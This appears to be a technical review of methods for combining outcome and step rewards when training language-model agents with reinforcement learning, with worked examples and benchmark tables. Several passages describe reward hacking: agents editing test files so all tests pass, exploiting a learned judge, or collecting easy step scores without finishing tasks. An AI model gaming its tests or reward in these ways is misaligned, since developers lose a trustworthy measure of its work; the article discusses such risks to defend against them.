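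The risk is greater when a language model judges whether the task succeeded, as in Tu and colleagues' experiments. Two of the researchers checked 20 randomly chosen verdicts and agreed with 19, but those verdicts were on test answers, not from a long training run in which a model could learn to exploit the judge.

A developer can reduce this risk by adding a separate check that takes priority over the outcome, as Liu does with financial regulations. For example, the check could heavily penalize a coding agent whenever it edits the tests, even if they all pass afterwards.

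## Should the two signals be combined before or after normalisation?

Normalising the outcome and process rewards separately and then adding them did better than adding them first in most direct comparisons, usually by a few points. But it can multiply the process reward's influence without any change to its weight λ, so a value that suits one order may be far too large for the other. For agents, the choice of which steps to compare with each other matters at least as much.

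### The two orders on four episodes

A developer who uses GRPO can add the rewards and normalise the total:

$$A_i = \frac{(R_i + \lambda P_i) - \mu_{R+\lambda P}}{\sigma_{R+\lambda P}}$$

The alternative is to normalise each signal and add the advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R} + \lambda\,\frac{P_i - \mu_P}{\sigma_P}$$

The table applies both to the four example episodes, with λ = 1 and the mean step score as the process term $P$.

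| Episode | Result | Mean step score | Added first | Outcome advantage | Process advantage | Normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 0.80 | +1.09 | +1 | +0.84 | +1.84 |
| B | Success | 0.65 | +0.84 | +1 | −0.08 | +0.92 |
| C | Failure | 0.80 | −0.62 | −1 | +0.84 | −0.16 |
| D | Failure | 0.40 | −1.31 | −1 | −1.61 | −2.61 |

Both orders rank the episodes the same way, but normalising first almost stops discouraging the failed episode C and doubles the penalty for D.

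The cause is the difference in spread. The outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.50 and the mean step scores one of only 0.16, so dividing each signal by its own spread stretches the step scores about three times as much. Within a group, normalising first is the same as adding first with an effective process weight of

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_P}$$

apart from the overall size of the advantages. Here that is 0.50 / 0.163, or about 3.1. This is well above the limit of 1 that guarantees every success a higher reward than every failure. When normalising first, any λ above 1.19 would make C more likely. When adding first, that would take a λ above 3.6.

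The effective weight also changes from task to task. If the mean step scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, the effective weight would be 10. When a developer normalises first, the balance between the signals therefore depends on how much the attempts differ as well as on λ.

If normalisation only subtracts the mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, combining the signals before or after it gives the same result, $(R_i - \mu_R) + \lambda(P_i - \mu_P)$.

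### When every attempt has the same outcome

If all attempts fail or all succeed, only the process term trains the agent, and the order determines how strongly. In a group with only the failed episodes C and D, adding the signals first gives +1 and −1, because λ cancels out. Normalising first gives +λ and −λ, so a small λ limits how much the agent learns from tasks it never solves. This is a clear advantage of normalising first, although training still favours C even if the PRM is wrong to score it higher.

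Dividing by a tiny spread also magnifies noise in the PRM's scores. Adding the signals first does this mainly in groups whose outcomes are all the same, because differing outcomes keep the divisor large. Normalising first can magnify noise in any group, because it always divides the step scores by their own spread, although a small λ limits the effect.

### How GDPO separates the rewards

GDPO, which NVIDIA published in January 2026, is the best-known method that normalises each reward before adding them together. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that adding the rewards first loses information. Suppose an agent makes two attempts at a task and can earn two rewards, each 0 or 1. The table shows the advantages for different totals, with the standard deviation computed as in the other examples.

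| Total rewards of the two attempts | GRPO | GDPO, before its last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| 1 and 2 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |

GRPO treats an attempt that earned both rewards like an attempt that earned only one. GDPO normalises each reward within the group, multiplies it by its weight and adds the results, so earning both counts double.

GDPO's last step normalises these sums across the whole training batch $B$:

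$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{A_i - \text{mean}_B(A)}{\text{std}_B(A) + \epsilon}$$

The mean is already zero, so this only rescales the advantages. It keeps updates from growing as a developer adds rewards, and it doesn't change the balance between the rewards. Without it, some training runs failed to converge.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to rewards that vary continuously, as step scores do. If the rewards are added before normalisation, an attempt's advantage depends only on its total, so GRPO can't distinguish two attempts that reach the same total in different ways. *BalCapRL* uses GDPO's approach to train models that describe images.

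The argument about lost information is weaker than it seems, because GDPO also reduces each attempt to one number and can also produce ties. In an example from Liu, Dong and colleagues, the first two of three attempts earn one reward and the third earns the other. They say GDPO would give these attempts non-zero advantages, but the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights the advantages are zero, as in GRPO.

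GDPO does change how much a rare reward counts. Suppose one of four attempts gives a correct answer in the wrong format, two give wrong answers in the right format, and the last earns nothing. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, +0.58. GDPO, before its last step, gives the correct answer +0.73 and the two well-formatted ones +0.42, because fewer attempts were correct than well formatted. This helps when success is rare and valuable, but a rare reward may be unimportant.

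### Results for tool calls and mathematics

For tool calling, Liu, Dong and colleagues used the format and correctness rewards from *ToolRL*. The table shows percentages on the BFCL benchmark, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26 | 0 |
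| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.20 | 81.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO | 40.87 | 82.23 |

GDPO did better on both measures, but this is weak evidence about agents with long episodes. On the benchmark's multi-turn tasks, the larger model scored only 4.59% with GDPO and 3.14% with GRPO.

The version without division by the standard deviation never learned the format. One likely reason is that the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. In groups where all attempts are equally correct, the division strengthens the format signal, which otherwise stays small.

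In the team's mathematics experiment, moderate changes to the weight of an easy length reward had little effect under either GDPO or GRPO. Lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. Normalising the rewards separately therefore didn't stop the easy one from dominating.

Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer worked better. The table shows AIME results for a 7-billion-parameter model, in percent.

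| Length reward goes to | Method | Accuracy | Over-long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| Every short answer | GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| Every short answer | GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Correct short answers only | GRPO | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| Correct short answers only | GDPO | 57.7 | 12.3 |

Only GDPO combined with the conditional reward beat the untrained model's accuracy. The condition also made the weights work as intended, since lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long answers. A developer whose agent collects easy step scores instead of finishing tasks should therefore try a conditional reward before tuning λ.

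GDPO's advantage was largest on the hardest problems. With the unconditional length reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% on AIME after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. In the GRPO run, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 training steps. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods scored within 0.6 points of each other on the four benchmarks other than AIME.

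The team also trained that model to write programs, with rewards for passing tests and for short solutions that passed them all. GDPO raised the pass rate by 1.1 to 3.3 points on four benchmarks. When the team added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were almost equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and were less often too long.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a smaller and less consistent benefit when they compared GDPO with GRPO in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, which tests their own method of training a separate policy for each reward. For tool calling, GDPO raised correct formatting from 64.4% to 93.8% and BFCL accuracy from 51.3% to 52.1%. On science questions, GDPO clearly beat GRPO with one of three models, and on helpfulness and safety it matched GRPO or did slightly worse.

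In the same study, GDPO's correctness dropped as the number of rewards rose from one to three, while ordinary GRPO's stayed fairly stable. This is consistent with separate normalisation giving easy rewards, such as format and length, a larger share of the update. However, Liang and colleagues describe GDPO's last step as normalising within each group rather than across the batch. If their code does the same, it removes the distinction between earning one reward and earning two, so this may not be a fair test of the original method.

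### GiGPO compares actions from the same state

GDPO's rewards score whole attempts. An agent method also has to decide which steps to compare when it computes a step's advantage.

GiGPO, from Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, compares actions that the agent took from the same state. Attempts at one task often return to the same web page or room, so the method can find these matches without running extra attempts. It gives each action its discounted reward-to-go, $G_t$, and the step advantage $A^S$ compares this return with the others from the same state:

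$$A^S_t = \frac{G_t - \text{mean}(G \text{ from the same state})}{F}$$

Here $F$ is either the standard deviation or simply 1. Feng and colleagues offer the second option because dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to groups whose returns barely differ. *State2State* (2026), which uses GiGPO to train agents, gives the combined advantage as

$$A_t = A^E + \omega A^S_t$$

where $A^E$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole episode and ω plays the role of λ.

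In the paper's example, an agent shopping online opens the wrong item from a results page, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. In another attempt, it clicks "next page" and never finds the item. With a discount of 0.95 and a purchase right after the correct click, the three actions from the results page compare as follows.

| Action | Return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | 0.95 | +0.81 |
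| Open the wrong item | 0.86 | +0.60 |
| Click "next page" | 0 | −1.41 |

The two items are in the right order, but the wrong one still gets positive credit because the agent recovered. Without the discount, they would tie.

GiGPO needs no PRM because both of its terms can come from the outcome. But if every attempt fails, all returns are zero and the step term adds nothing. If every attempt succeeds, the step term favours faster routes. An action from a state that occurs only once has nothing to be compared with, so its step advantage is zero.

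Feng and colleagues report gains over GRPO of more than 12% on ALFWorld's household tasks and more than 9% on WebShop's shopping tasks, with almost no extra computing time.

### iStar adds a learned step advantage

Exact matches between states are rare in open-ended tasks such as conversations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, therefore train a PRM to score each step. Their method, iStar, ranks the agent's attempts by outcome and trains the PRM to make the better attempt of each pair more likely relative to the worse one. A step's score is

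$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid \text{history})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid \text{history})}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the PRM, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent before the current update and β sets the scale. A step scores above zero if the PRM considers it more likely than the agent did. Nobody has to label individual steps.

iStar normalises these scores over all steps in the group and adds the result to the episode's outcome advantage:

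$$A_t = A^E + \alpha A^S_t$$

Here α corresponds to λ. The table shows success rates in percent for 7-billion-parameter models, with standard deviations over three random seeds. VisualSokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others.

| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
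| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

GiGPO's lead over GRPO on WebShop is 4 points here, less than half the lead its own paper reports. iStar's lead over GiGPO on WebShop is within the variation between seeds, but its lead on VisualSokoban is clearer.

The team also tested iStar on SOTOPIA, simulated social conversations in which a language model scores how well the agent met its goal. In hard scenarios, the score rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when a Llama model talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper reports these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2% and 7%.

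In another experiment, the team added the step scores to the outcome before computing any advantages. WebShop success was 81.3%, compared with 89.1% for iStar and 76.6% for the outcome alone. On VisualSokoban, the three versions reached 88.3%, 93.0% and 85.9%. This is the closest test of the two orders with agents, and adding the advantages did better. However, it used one seed, and the merged version put the step scores into the reward for the whole episode, so the drop may come from losing separate credit for each step. The experiment also used RLOO, which normally doesn't divide by a standard deviation, and without that division the order alone makes no difference.

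### RLAnything and OpenClaw-RL group by step number

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, add first but keep a separate reward for every step. A language model judges each step $m$ times as +1 or −1, and the step's reward is

$$R_t = O + \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} S_{t,j}$$

where $O$ is +1 if the episode succeeded and −1 if it failed, and $S_{t,j}$ is judgment $j$ of step $t$. The method then normalises these rewards across all attempts at the same step number, so it compares third steps with third steps. It also trains the judge, rewarding judgments that agree with the combined reward.

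With a fixed judge, this reward raised a 7-billion-parameter agent's success on ALFWorld from 39.0% to 51.1%. Training the judge as well raised it to 55.6%, and adjusting the difficulty of the tasks raised it to 60.2%. For an agent that operates a computer, the same three steps raised success from 40.4% to 48.3%, then 49.6%, then 52.1%. Both agents' training curves were higher with the combined reward than with the outcome reward alone.

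A weight of λ = 1 gave the highest ALFWorld success rate, 54.1%, compared with 48.0% at λ = 0.25 and 53.3% at λ = 4. At λ = 4, a step judged good in a failed episode can receive a higher reward than a step judged bad in a successful one. The small drop from λ = 1 to λ = 4 therefore suggests that the judgments were fairly reliable.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule with λ = 1. The judge also receives what happened after the step, such as a tool's output or a user's reply. The method groups by step number because the states of real systems, such as a command line, are hard to match. With the combined reward, a tool-using agent scored 0.25 on the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 0.19 with the outcome reward alone. An agent that operates a computer scored 0.33 compared with 0.31, but on the tasks it had trained on. The comparisons have no error bars, and neither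 paper tests normalising the two signals separately.

### Are steps with the same number comparable?

The same step number can fall at very different stages of a task. At step 10, one coding agent may be running its final test while another is still looking for the faulty file. Comparing attempts by step number better suits the reading agent in *Look Back to Reason Forward* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), because every attempt reads the same part of a long document at a given step and differs only in what the agent has remembered so far.

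They subtract the averages without dividing by standard deviations, then weight the outcome reward at 0.8 and the step reward at 0.2, equivalent to λ = 0.25. With 6,400 documents to read, accuracy was 66.1%, compared with 63.3% with the outcome reward alone. When the step reward's weight was 0.8, accuracy fell to 52.0%.

Episodes of different lengths cause another problem. The next table shows each step's advantage in the four example episodes under the RLAnything rule and under iStar's way of combining advantages, with the PRM's scores in place of iStar's own and all weights set to 1. For the RLAnything rule, the step scores range from −1 to 1.

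| Episode | Result | Added first, grouped by step number | Normalised first, all steps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 1.09, 1.30, 1.02 | 1.91, 0.54, 1.91 |
| B | Success | 0.91, 0.47, 0.88, 1.00 | 1.46, −1.29, 1.46, 1.46 |
| C | Failure | −0.91, −0.36, −0.53, −1.00, then 0 four times | −0.54 for each of eight steps |
| D | Failure | −1.09, −1.40, −1.38 | −1.00, −2.83, −3.29 |

Only C reaches steps 5 to 8, so under the RLAnything rule those steps have nothing to be compared with and get zero, even though the episode failed. A failed attempt that runs longer than the successful ones would therefore get no outcome penalty for its extra steps. Normalising the outcome separately avoids this, because the failure then counts against every step.

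The RLAnything rule still makes B's weak second step more likely because the episode succeeded, while iStar's combination makes that step less likely.

### How episode length changes each step's share

The outcome advantage itself can give one kind of episode more weight when lengths differ. In the four episodes, the successes have 7 steps in total and the failures have 11. If each step gets +1 in a success and −1 in a failure, and all steps count equally, the advantages add up to −4. The longer failures then influence training more than the shorter successes.

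Some methods copy the outcome to every step before normalising, which lowers the mean from 0.50 to 0.39. Steps from successful episodes then get +1.25 and steps from failed ones get −0.80, and the values sum to zero across all steps. Another option is to give every episode the same total weight, so each of C's eight steps counts for an eighth and each of A's three steps for a third.

Credit that is balanced across steps can still be unbalanced across the tool calls within them. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies agents trained on the outcome alone, with the outcome copied to every turn before normalisation. The paper proves that tool calls get negative credit overall whenever failed attempts contain more tool-call text per turn than successful ones. Agents often retry after a failed call, so failed attempts also tend to be longer. Averaging over all generated tokens gives those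 attempts extra weight, which turned the overall credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches. During training, accuracy and the share of tool calls that ran successfully both fell.

The paper's remedy adds the same amount to the advantage of every tool-call token for a task, just enough to keep the average from being negative. The method also compares attempts with and without tools, and replays tool calls from successful attempts. Together, the three changes raised average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 4.61 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.61 points for a 3-billion-parameter one.

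Adding normalised step scores doesn't correct the imbalance by itself. In iStar's combination, the process advantages of the 18 example steps add up to zero, so the total remains −4.

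## When do explicit step rewards beat the outcome reward alone?

Explicit step rewards have beaten the outcome reward alone most clearly when training small models that rarely succeed at first and get only a few attempts at each task. With more attempts per task, outcome-only training has also worked well on tasks of up to 80 turns. None of the studies below adds step rewards to training with that many attempts, so it's unclear how much they would still help.

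### The case for a process weight of zero

DeepSeek gave three reasons for leaving process reward models (PRMs) out of R1, its 2025 reasoning model. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is right is difficult, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM encourages reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computing time and complicates the pipeline. The first reason is weaker for agents, because tool calls mark clear steps, but the other two still apply.

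*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) adds a mathematical argument. GRPO gives every step of an episode the same advantage, but when several attempts begin with exactly the same text, their updates to that text add up. Suppose a coding agent tries a task four times. Attempts 1 and 2 succeed, and 3 and 4 fail. The mean outcome and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1.

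| Step | Attempts that take it | Share that succeed | Sum of advantages | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right file | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | +1 | +0.33 |
| Open the wrong file | 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Open the right file, then run the failing test | 1, 2 | 1 | +2 | +1 |
| Open the right file, then edit without testing | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Training makes the agent more likely to open the right file, even though attempt 3 opened it and failed. The update is the same as if a PRM had scored each step by the share of attempts that succeeded after it, much as *Math-Shepherd* labels steps. The proof assumes one update per batch and equal weight for all tokens.

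These hidden step rewards restate the ordinary GRPO update, so they add no information and can't help when every attempt fails. They also require attempts to match word for word, including the agent's reasoning. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with six attempts per problem, all but 12 of 6,700 groups had some overlap, but even a single shared token counts as overlap. Sullivan and Koller did not test tool-using agents.

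They also point out that ordinary GRPO may discourage a successful attempt that shares its opening with failed ones. If three attempts share an opening and only one succeeds, the opening may get a negative advantage three times. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides the update for shared text by the number of attempts that share it. (This λ is not the process weight.) Across five mathematics benchmarks, a Qwen model averaged 55.8% with λ-GRPO and 48.4% with ordinary GRPO in one setting, and 57.4% and 53.9% in another. The model scored 51.8% before training, so part of the gain in the first setting came from avoiding the harm done by ordinary GRPO. With a smaller Llama model, λ-GRPO scored 1.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO in one setting and 0.2 points lower in the other.

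### More attempts instead of step rewards

Outcome-only GRPO needs mixed groups, with at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ attempts is mixed is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that small groups, rather than a lack of step rewards, have held back outcome-only training. At a 5% success rate, 34% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, compared with 81% of groups of 32.

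The CANOPY method uses 32 attempts per task and keeps the hardest tasks. It makes only one update per batch, so the agent always learns from its current behaviour. The method also penalizes drift from the original model. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. Training Qwen3-14B on 90 AppWorld tasks raised its success rate on the standard test set from 22.8% to 79.5%, with up to 50 turns per attempt. Allowing the trained agent 100 turns and a longer context raised this to 83.2%. A similar setup, with 16 attempts per task and up to 80 turns, raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 31.3% to 47.9%.

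The team then changed one part of the AppWorld training at a time.

| Change | Effect on success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two updates per batch instead of one | −17.4 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for drift | −7.0 |
| Hardest tasks removed | −6.0 |
| Every attempt weighted equally, whatever its length | −5.4 |
| Reward for the share of tests passed | −1.8 |

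The version with eight attempts also trained on a quarter as much data, so the 16.4 points don't come from mixed groups alone. Each row is a single training run, so the last difference could easily be due to chance. Partial credit for the final tests is still an outcome reward. The experiments show that outcome-only training can produce large gains, but they don't rule out further gains from adding step rewards.

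The approach also needs many attempts. The run used 2,880 per update, or about 259,000 in total. For tasks that the agent solves only 1% of the time, it would need about 160 attempts per task for 80% of groups to contain both successes and failures.

Outcome-only training has also helped a larger model. Microsoft's *ThinkingBox* (2026) describes customer-service tasks in which a program checks the records an agent leaves behind. After 50 training steps with a reward for the final state, Qwen3.8-27B passed 107 of 507 tasks in all 20 attempts, up from 38 before training. The published comparison doesn't include a model trained on step rewards.

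### Scoring steps when every attempt fails

A judge that looks at individual steps can separate good ones from bad ones even in a group without a single success. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, use a decision model, which answers yes/no questions with probabilities. Their method, DM-PRM, asks it one question about each step: did the step make progress toward completing the task? If $p_t$ is the probability of "yes", the step's advantage is

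$$A_t = A_t^{\text{RL}} + w\,\frac{p_t - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\ 0.1)}$$

Here $A_t^{\text{RL}}$ is the advantage from the underlying method, $w$ is the process weight, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group. The minimum of 0.1 keeps the method from magnifying tiny differences. Each step gets credit only for its own score.

Training used Qwen2.5-1.5B with eight attempts per task. In the first round, 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of 16 WebShop groups had no successful attempts. The table shows final success rates in percent.

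| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO + DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO + DM-PRM | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO + DM-PRM | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

DM-PRM's gains over GRPO are among the largest from step rewards for agents. GraphGPO and GiGPO already derive step credit from states that several attempts share, and DM-PRM improved on these two methods by only 2 to 7 points. On WebShop, GraphGPO alone did slightly better than GRPO with DM-PRM. Much of the gain over GRPO may therefore come from having good step credit of any kind, rather than from using a judge.

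The scores needed a different baseline on WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases score low on average and searches score high. Suppose the average is 0.5 for all steps and 0.2 for purchases. Measured against the overall average, a fairly good purchase scoring 0.4 would get negative credit, and the agent would learn to browse instead of buying. The team avoided this by comparing each step only with others of the same type.

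The quality of the scorer mattered even more. One test replaced the decision model with a rule that gave a score of 1 to any valid step that had an effect and wasn't a repeat. After 60 updates, success in familiar ALFWorld rooms was 11.4% with the rule, 37.1% with plain GRPO and 72.1% with DM-PRM. The rule had taught the agent to look around, check its inventory and examine objects, which count as having an effect but rarely help. These are single runs, but the gap is very large.

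Scoring cost less than $20 per training run and took under 2% of the training time. However, the decision model is closed, and nobody outside its developer knows what data it was trained on.

### Getting step credit from the outcome

The other approach is to work out which steps contributed to the final result. Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, combine a judge with direct tests. Their method, ProVer, applies when some attempts at a task succeed, but fewer than half. A language model compares a successful attempt with the failures and picks out up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference. The method then restores the state before those turns and lets the agent finish the task eight times, and does the same from the state after them. The difference in success rates is

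$$\hat{\Delta} = \hat{V}_{\text{after}} - \hat{V}_{\text{before}}$$

If two of eight continuations succeed when started before the selected turns and six of eight succeed when started after them, the difference in success rate, $\hat{\Delta}$, is 0.5. ProVer adds this difference to the GRPO advantage of those turns and ignores negative differences.

The table shows average performance in percent on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions. Every version started from the same two Qwen3.5 models.

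| Training method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| Step scores taken directly from a language model | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| Continuations around randomly chosen turns | Not tested | 59.7 |
| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

The random version shows that the continuations help only if they test a promising part of the episode. The direct scores came from the same language model that ProVer uses as its judge, so checking the judge's choice also seems to help. However, the team trained each version only once and repeated only the evaluations.

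Ignoring negative differences biases the bonus upward. If the agent succeeds half the time both before and after a useless segment, and each side gets eight continuations, the measured difference will still be positive about 40% of the time. The segment would get a bonus of about 0.1 on average. ProVer also needs an environment that developers can rewind, and it can't help when every attempt fails.

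*ATTNSR* (2026) avoids extra attempts by using the model's attention, which measures how much it draws on each earlier part of the text when it writes the next part. The method traces attention backwards from the final step to estimate how relevant each earlier step was, then shares out a reward in proportion:

$$s_t = 0.25 \cdot C \cdot (R - \bar{R}) \cdot p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the step's share, $R$ is the outcome, $\bar{R}$ is a running average of outcomes, and $C$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how clear the attention pattern is. If the average outcome is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.5, the steps in a successful run split 0.05, so a step with a 40% share gets 0.02. The steps in a failed run with the same $C$ split −0.075. The final step also receives the full outcome reward.

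Attention-based rewards can credit a harmful step in a successful episode, because attention shows what the model drew on rather than what caused the result. They still helped a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. PPO with a critic solved 91.2% of the tasks, and adding attention-based rewards raised this to 97.1%, or 266 of 274. Splitting the reward by position instead, with larger shares for later steps, gave 92.3%.

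On WebShop, the success rate rose only from 40.2% to 41.0%, while a score for partial success fell by a point. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, success rose from 28.6% to 30.9%. Only the ALFWorld gain was statistically clear, and that test doesn't measure how much results would vary across repeated training runs.

### Which kind of credit is easier to hack?

An agent can exploit independent step scores more easily, because it can earn high scores without succeeding at the task. Examples include the rule that rewarded any step with an effect and the video-editing agent that kept inspecting footage. DM-PRM reduces this risk by showing the decision model a log of actions and their results, which makes it harder for the agent to earn credit with a persuasive explanation. The decision model is also given whether the episode succeeded, so its judgements aren't fully independent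 of the outcome.

Step rewards derived from the outcome are harder for an agent to earn without affecting the result. AttnSR gives a failed episode no positive step reward when outcomes are 0 or 1. In ProVer, persuading the judge only gets a segment tested, and the bonus depends on whether the agent then succeeds more often.

But outcome-derived credit doesn't protect against an agent gaming the outcome itself. Suppose a coding agent changes the test file so that every test passes. If one of eight continuations succeeds before the change and all eight succeed after it, ProVer would add 0.875 to the advantage of the cheating step. A judge with a rule against editing tests could give the same step a low score. A developer may therefore want independent judgements to detect cheating, even when outcome-derived credit measures progress better.

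iStar falls between the two, because it trains its step scorer on outcomes. The scorer can still make mistakes that an agent learns to exploit.

### The return of learned critics

A learned critic also uses the outcome to assign credit to each step. Many developers dropped critics in favour of GRPO, but some have returned to them for long tasks. According to the news article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai trained earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched to PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2. Attempts had become so long that Z.ai split them into pieces, and the pieces were hard to compare with a group average.

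In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe SAO, which they say Z.ai used in training GLM-5.2. Under GRPO, a finished attempt has to wait for the slowest one in its group, and by then the model may have changed. SAO makes one attempt per task and trains on it as soon as it finishes, using the critic's estimate as the baseline.

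The critic needs careful training for this to work. SAO updates it twice for every update of the agent and trains it on much more data beforehand. It also keeps the critic's attention layers fixed and skips over tool outputs when it calculates advantages.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, allowed up to 300 turns, solved 23.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks before training, 27.0% after training with an improved version of GRPO, and 29.8% after training with SAO. On four mathematics benchmarks where the model could run Python code, SAO led the same version of GRPO by 3.8 to 4.3 points. Part of SAO's lead may come from task variety rather than step credit, because each SAO batch covered 128 tasks and each GRPO batch only 16.

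*NINJA* (2026), which trains agents to find the code responsible for a bug, also reports better results with PPO than with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a critic. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), however, found that PPO did worse on average than a method that reads value estimates from the agent's internal states, with both models tested. The paper suggests that a separate critic may lag behind the changing agent and add noise. That would fit Liu, Kai and colleagues' finding that a critic ranked early actions in household tasks little better than chance.

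### Why do the studies disagree?

The strength of the baseline explains part of the disagreement. ALFWorld is the one benchmark that DM-PRM, ProVer and AttnSR all improved on clearly.

| Model size | Baseline | Baseline success (%) | Added step credit | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 66.3 | DM-PRM | +23.7 |
| 1.5 billion | GiGPO | 86.3 | DM-PRM | +4.9 |
| 1.5 billion | GraphGPO | 88.6 | DM-PRM | +5.5 |
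| 2 billion | GRPO | 84.1 | ProVer | +6.7 |
| 4 billion | GRPO | 93.8 | ProVer | +4.5 |
| 7 billion | PPO | 91.2 | AttnSR | +5.8 |

The largest gain came with the weakest baseline, but a baseline above 90% leaves little room to improve. Adding step rewards removed about 36% to 72% of the remaining failures, and this share had no clear link to model size.

The number of training attempts is probably the most important difference between Pu and colleagues' study and the others. CANOPY used about 13 times as many as DM-PRM, which used 19,200. Step rewards may therefore partly replace exploration when a developer can't run as many attempts. Extra GRPO attempts didn't help in ProVer's comparison, which seems to contradict this. But ProVer needed only 2 to 17% more generated text per update than GRPO with the larger model, so the comparison tested a much smaller increase than going from 8 attempts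 per task to 32.

**Starting success rate.** CANOPY's 14-billion-parameter model already solved 22.8% of its test tasks before training, and groups without any success disappeared within about ten updates. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the DM-PRM study started at 7.6% on ALFWorld and 4.4% on WebShop, so it had much less to learn from outcomes at first. But even when the starting rate is low, step rewards may not make hard tasks useful for training. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter agent trained with turn-level process rewards gained more from short, relatively easy tasks than from harder or longer ones.

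Episode length only partly explains when step rewards help. AttnSR had no clear effect on WebShop, where PPO's episodes averaged 6 steps, compared with 19 on ALFWorld. Its paper suggests that step credit matters less in short episodes. But DM-PRM gained 13 points on WebShop, and CANOPY did well without step rewards on much longer tasks. Long episodes make credit assignment harder, but developers can average out some of the noise by using more attempts.

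Whether step rewards help may also depend on how much of an episode a test can check. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) measures the share of necessary steps whose correctness a test reveals. In a synthetic task, concentrating a fixed amount of credit on selected steps helped only when this share was above about 80%. Tests of the final state covered only about 15% of the necessary steps, because they gave one result for a chain of five to eight steps. The same trade-off doesn't fully apply to ProVer, because its continuations provide new information and it leaves the ordinary credit for other steps in place.

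All the direct tests of DM-PRM, ProVer and AttnSR used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and most of the results come from ALFWorld and WebShop. Both have clear goals and a limited range of actions, which makes steps easier to judge than in a large software project. Larger models have been used mainly in studies of outcome-only training and critics. The most useful experiment still to be run would train one larger model on long software tasks, with and without step rewards, at both 8 and 32 attempts per task, keeping total compute equal across runs.
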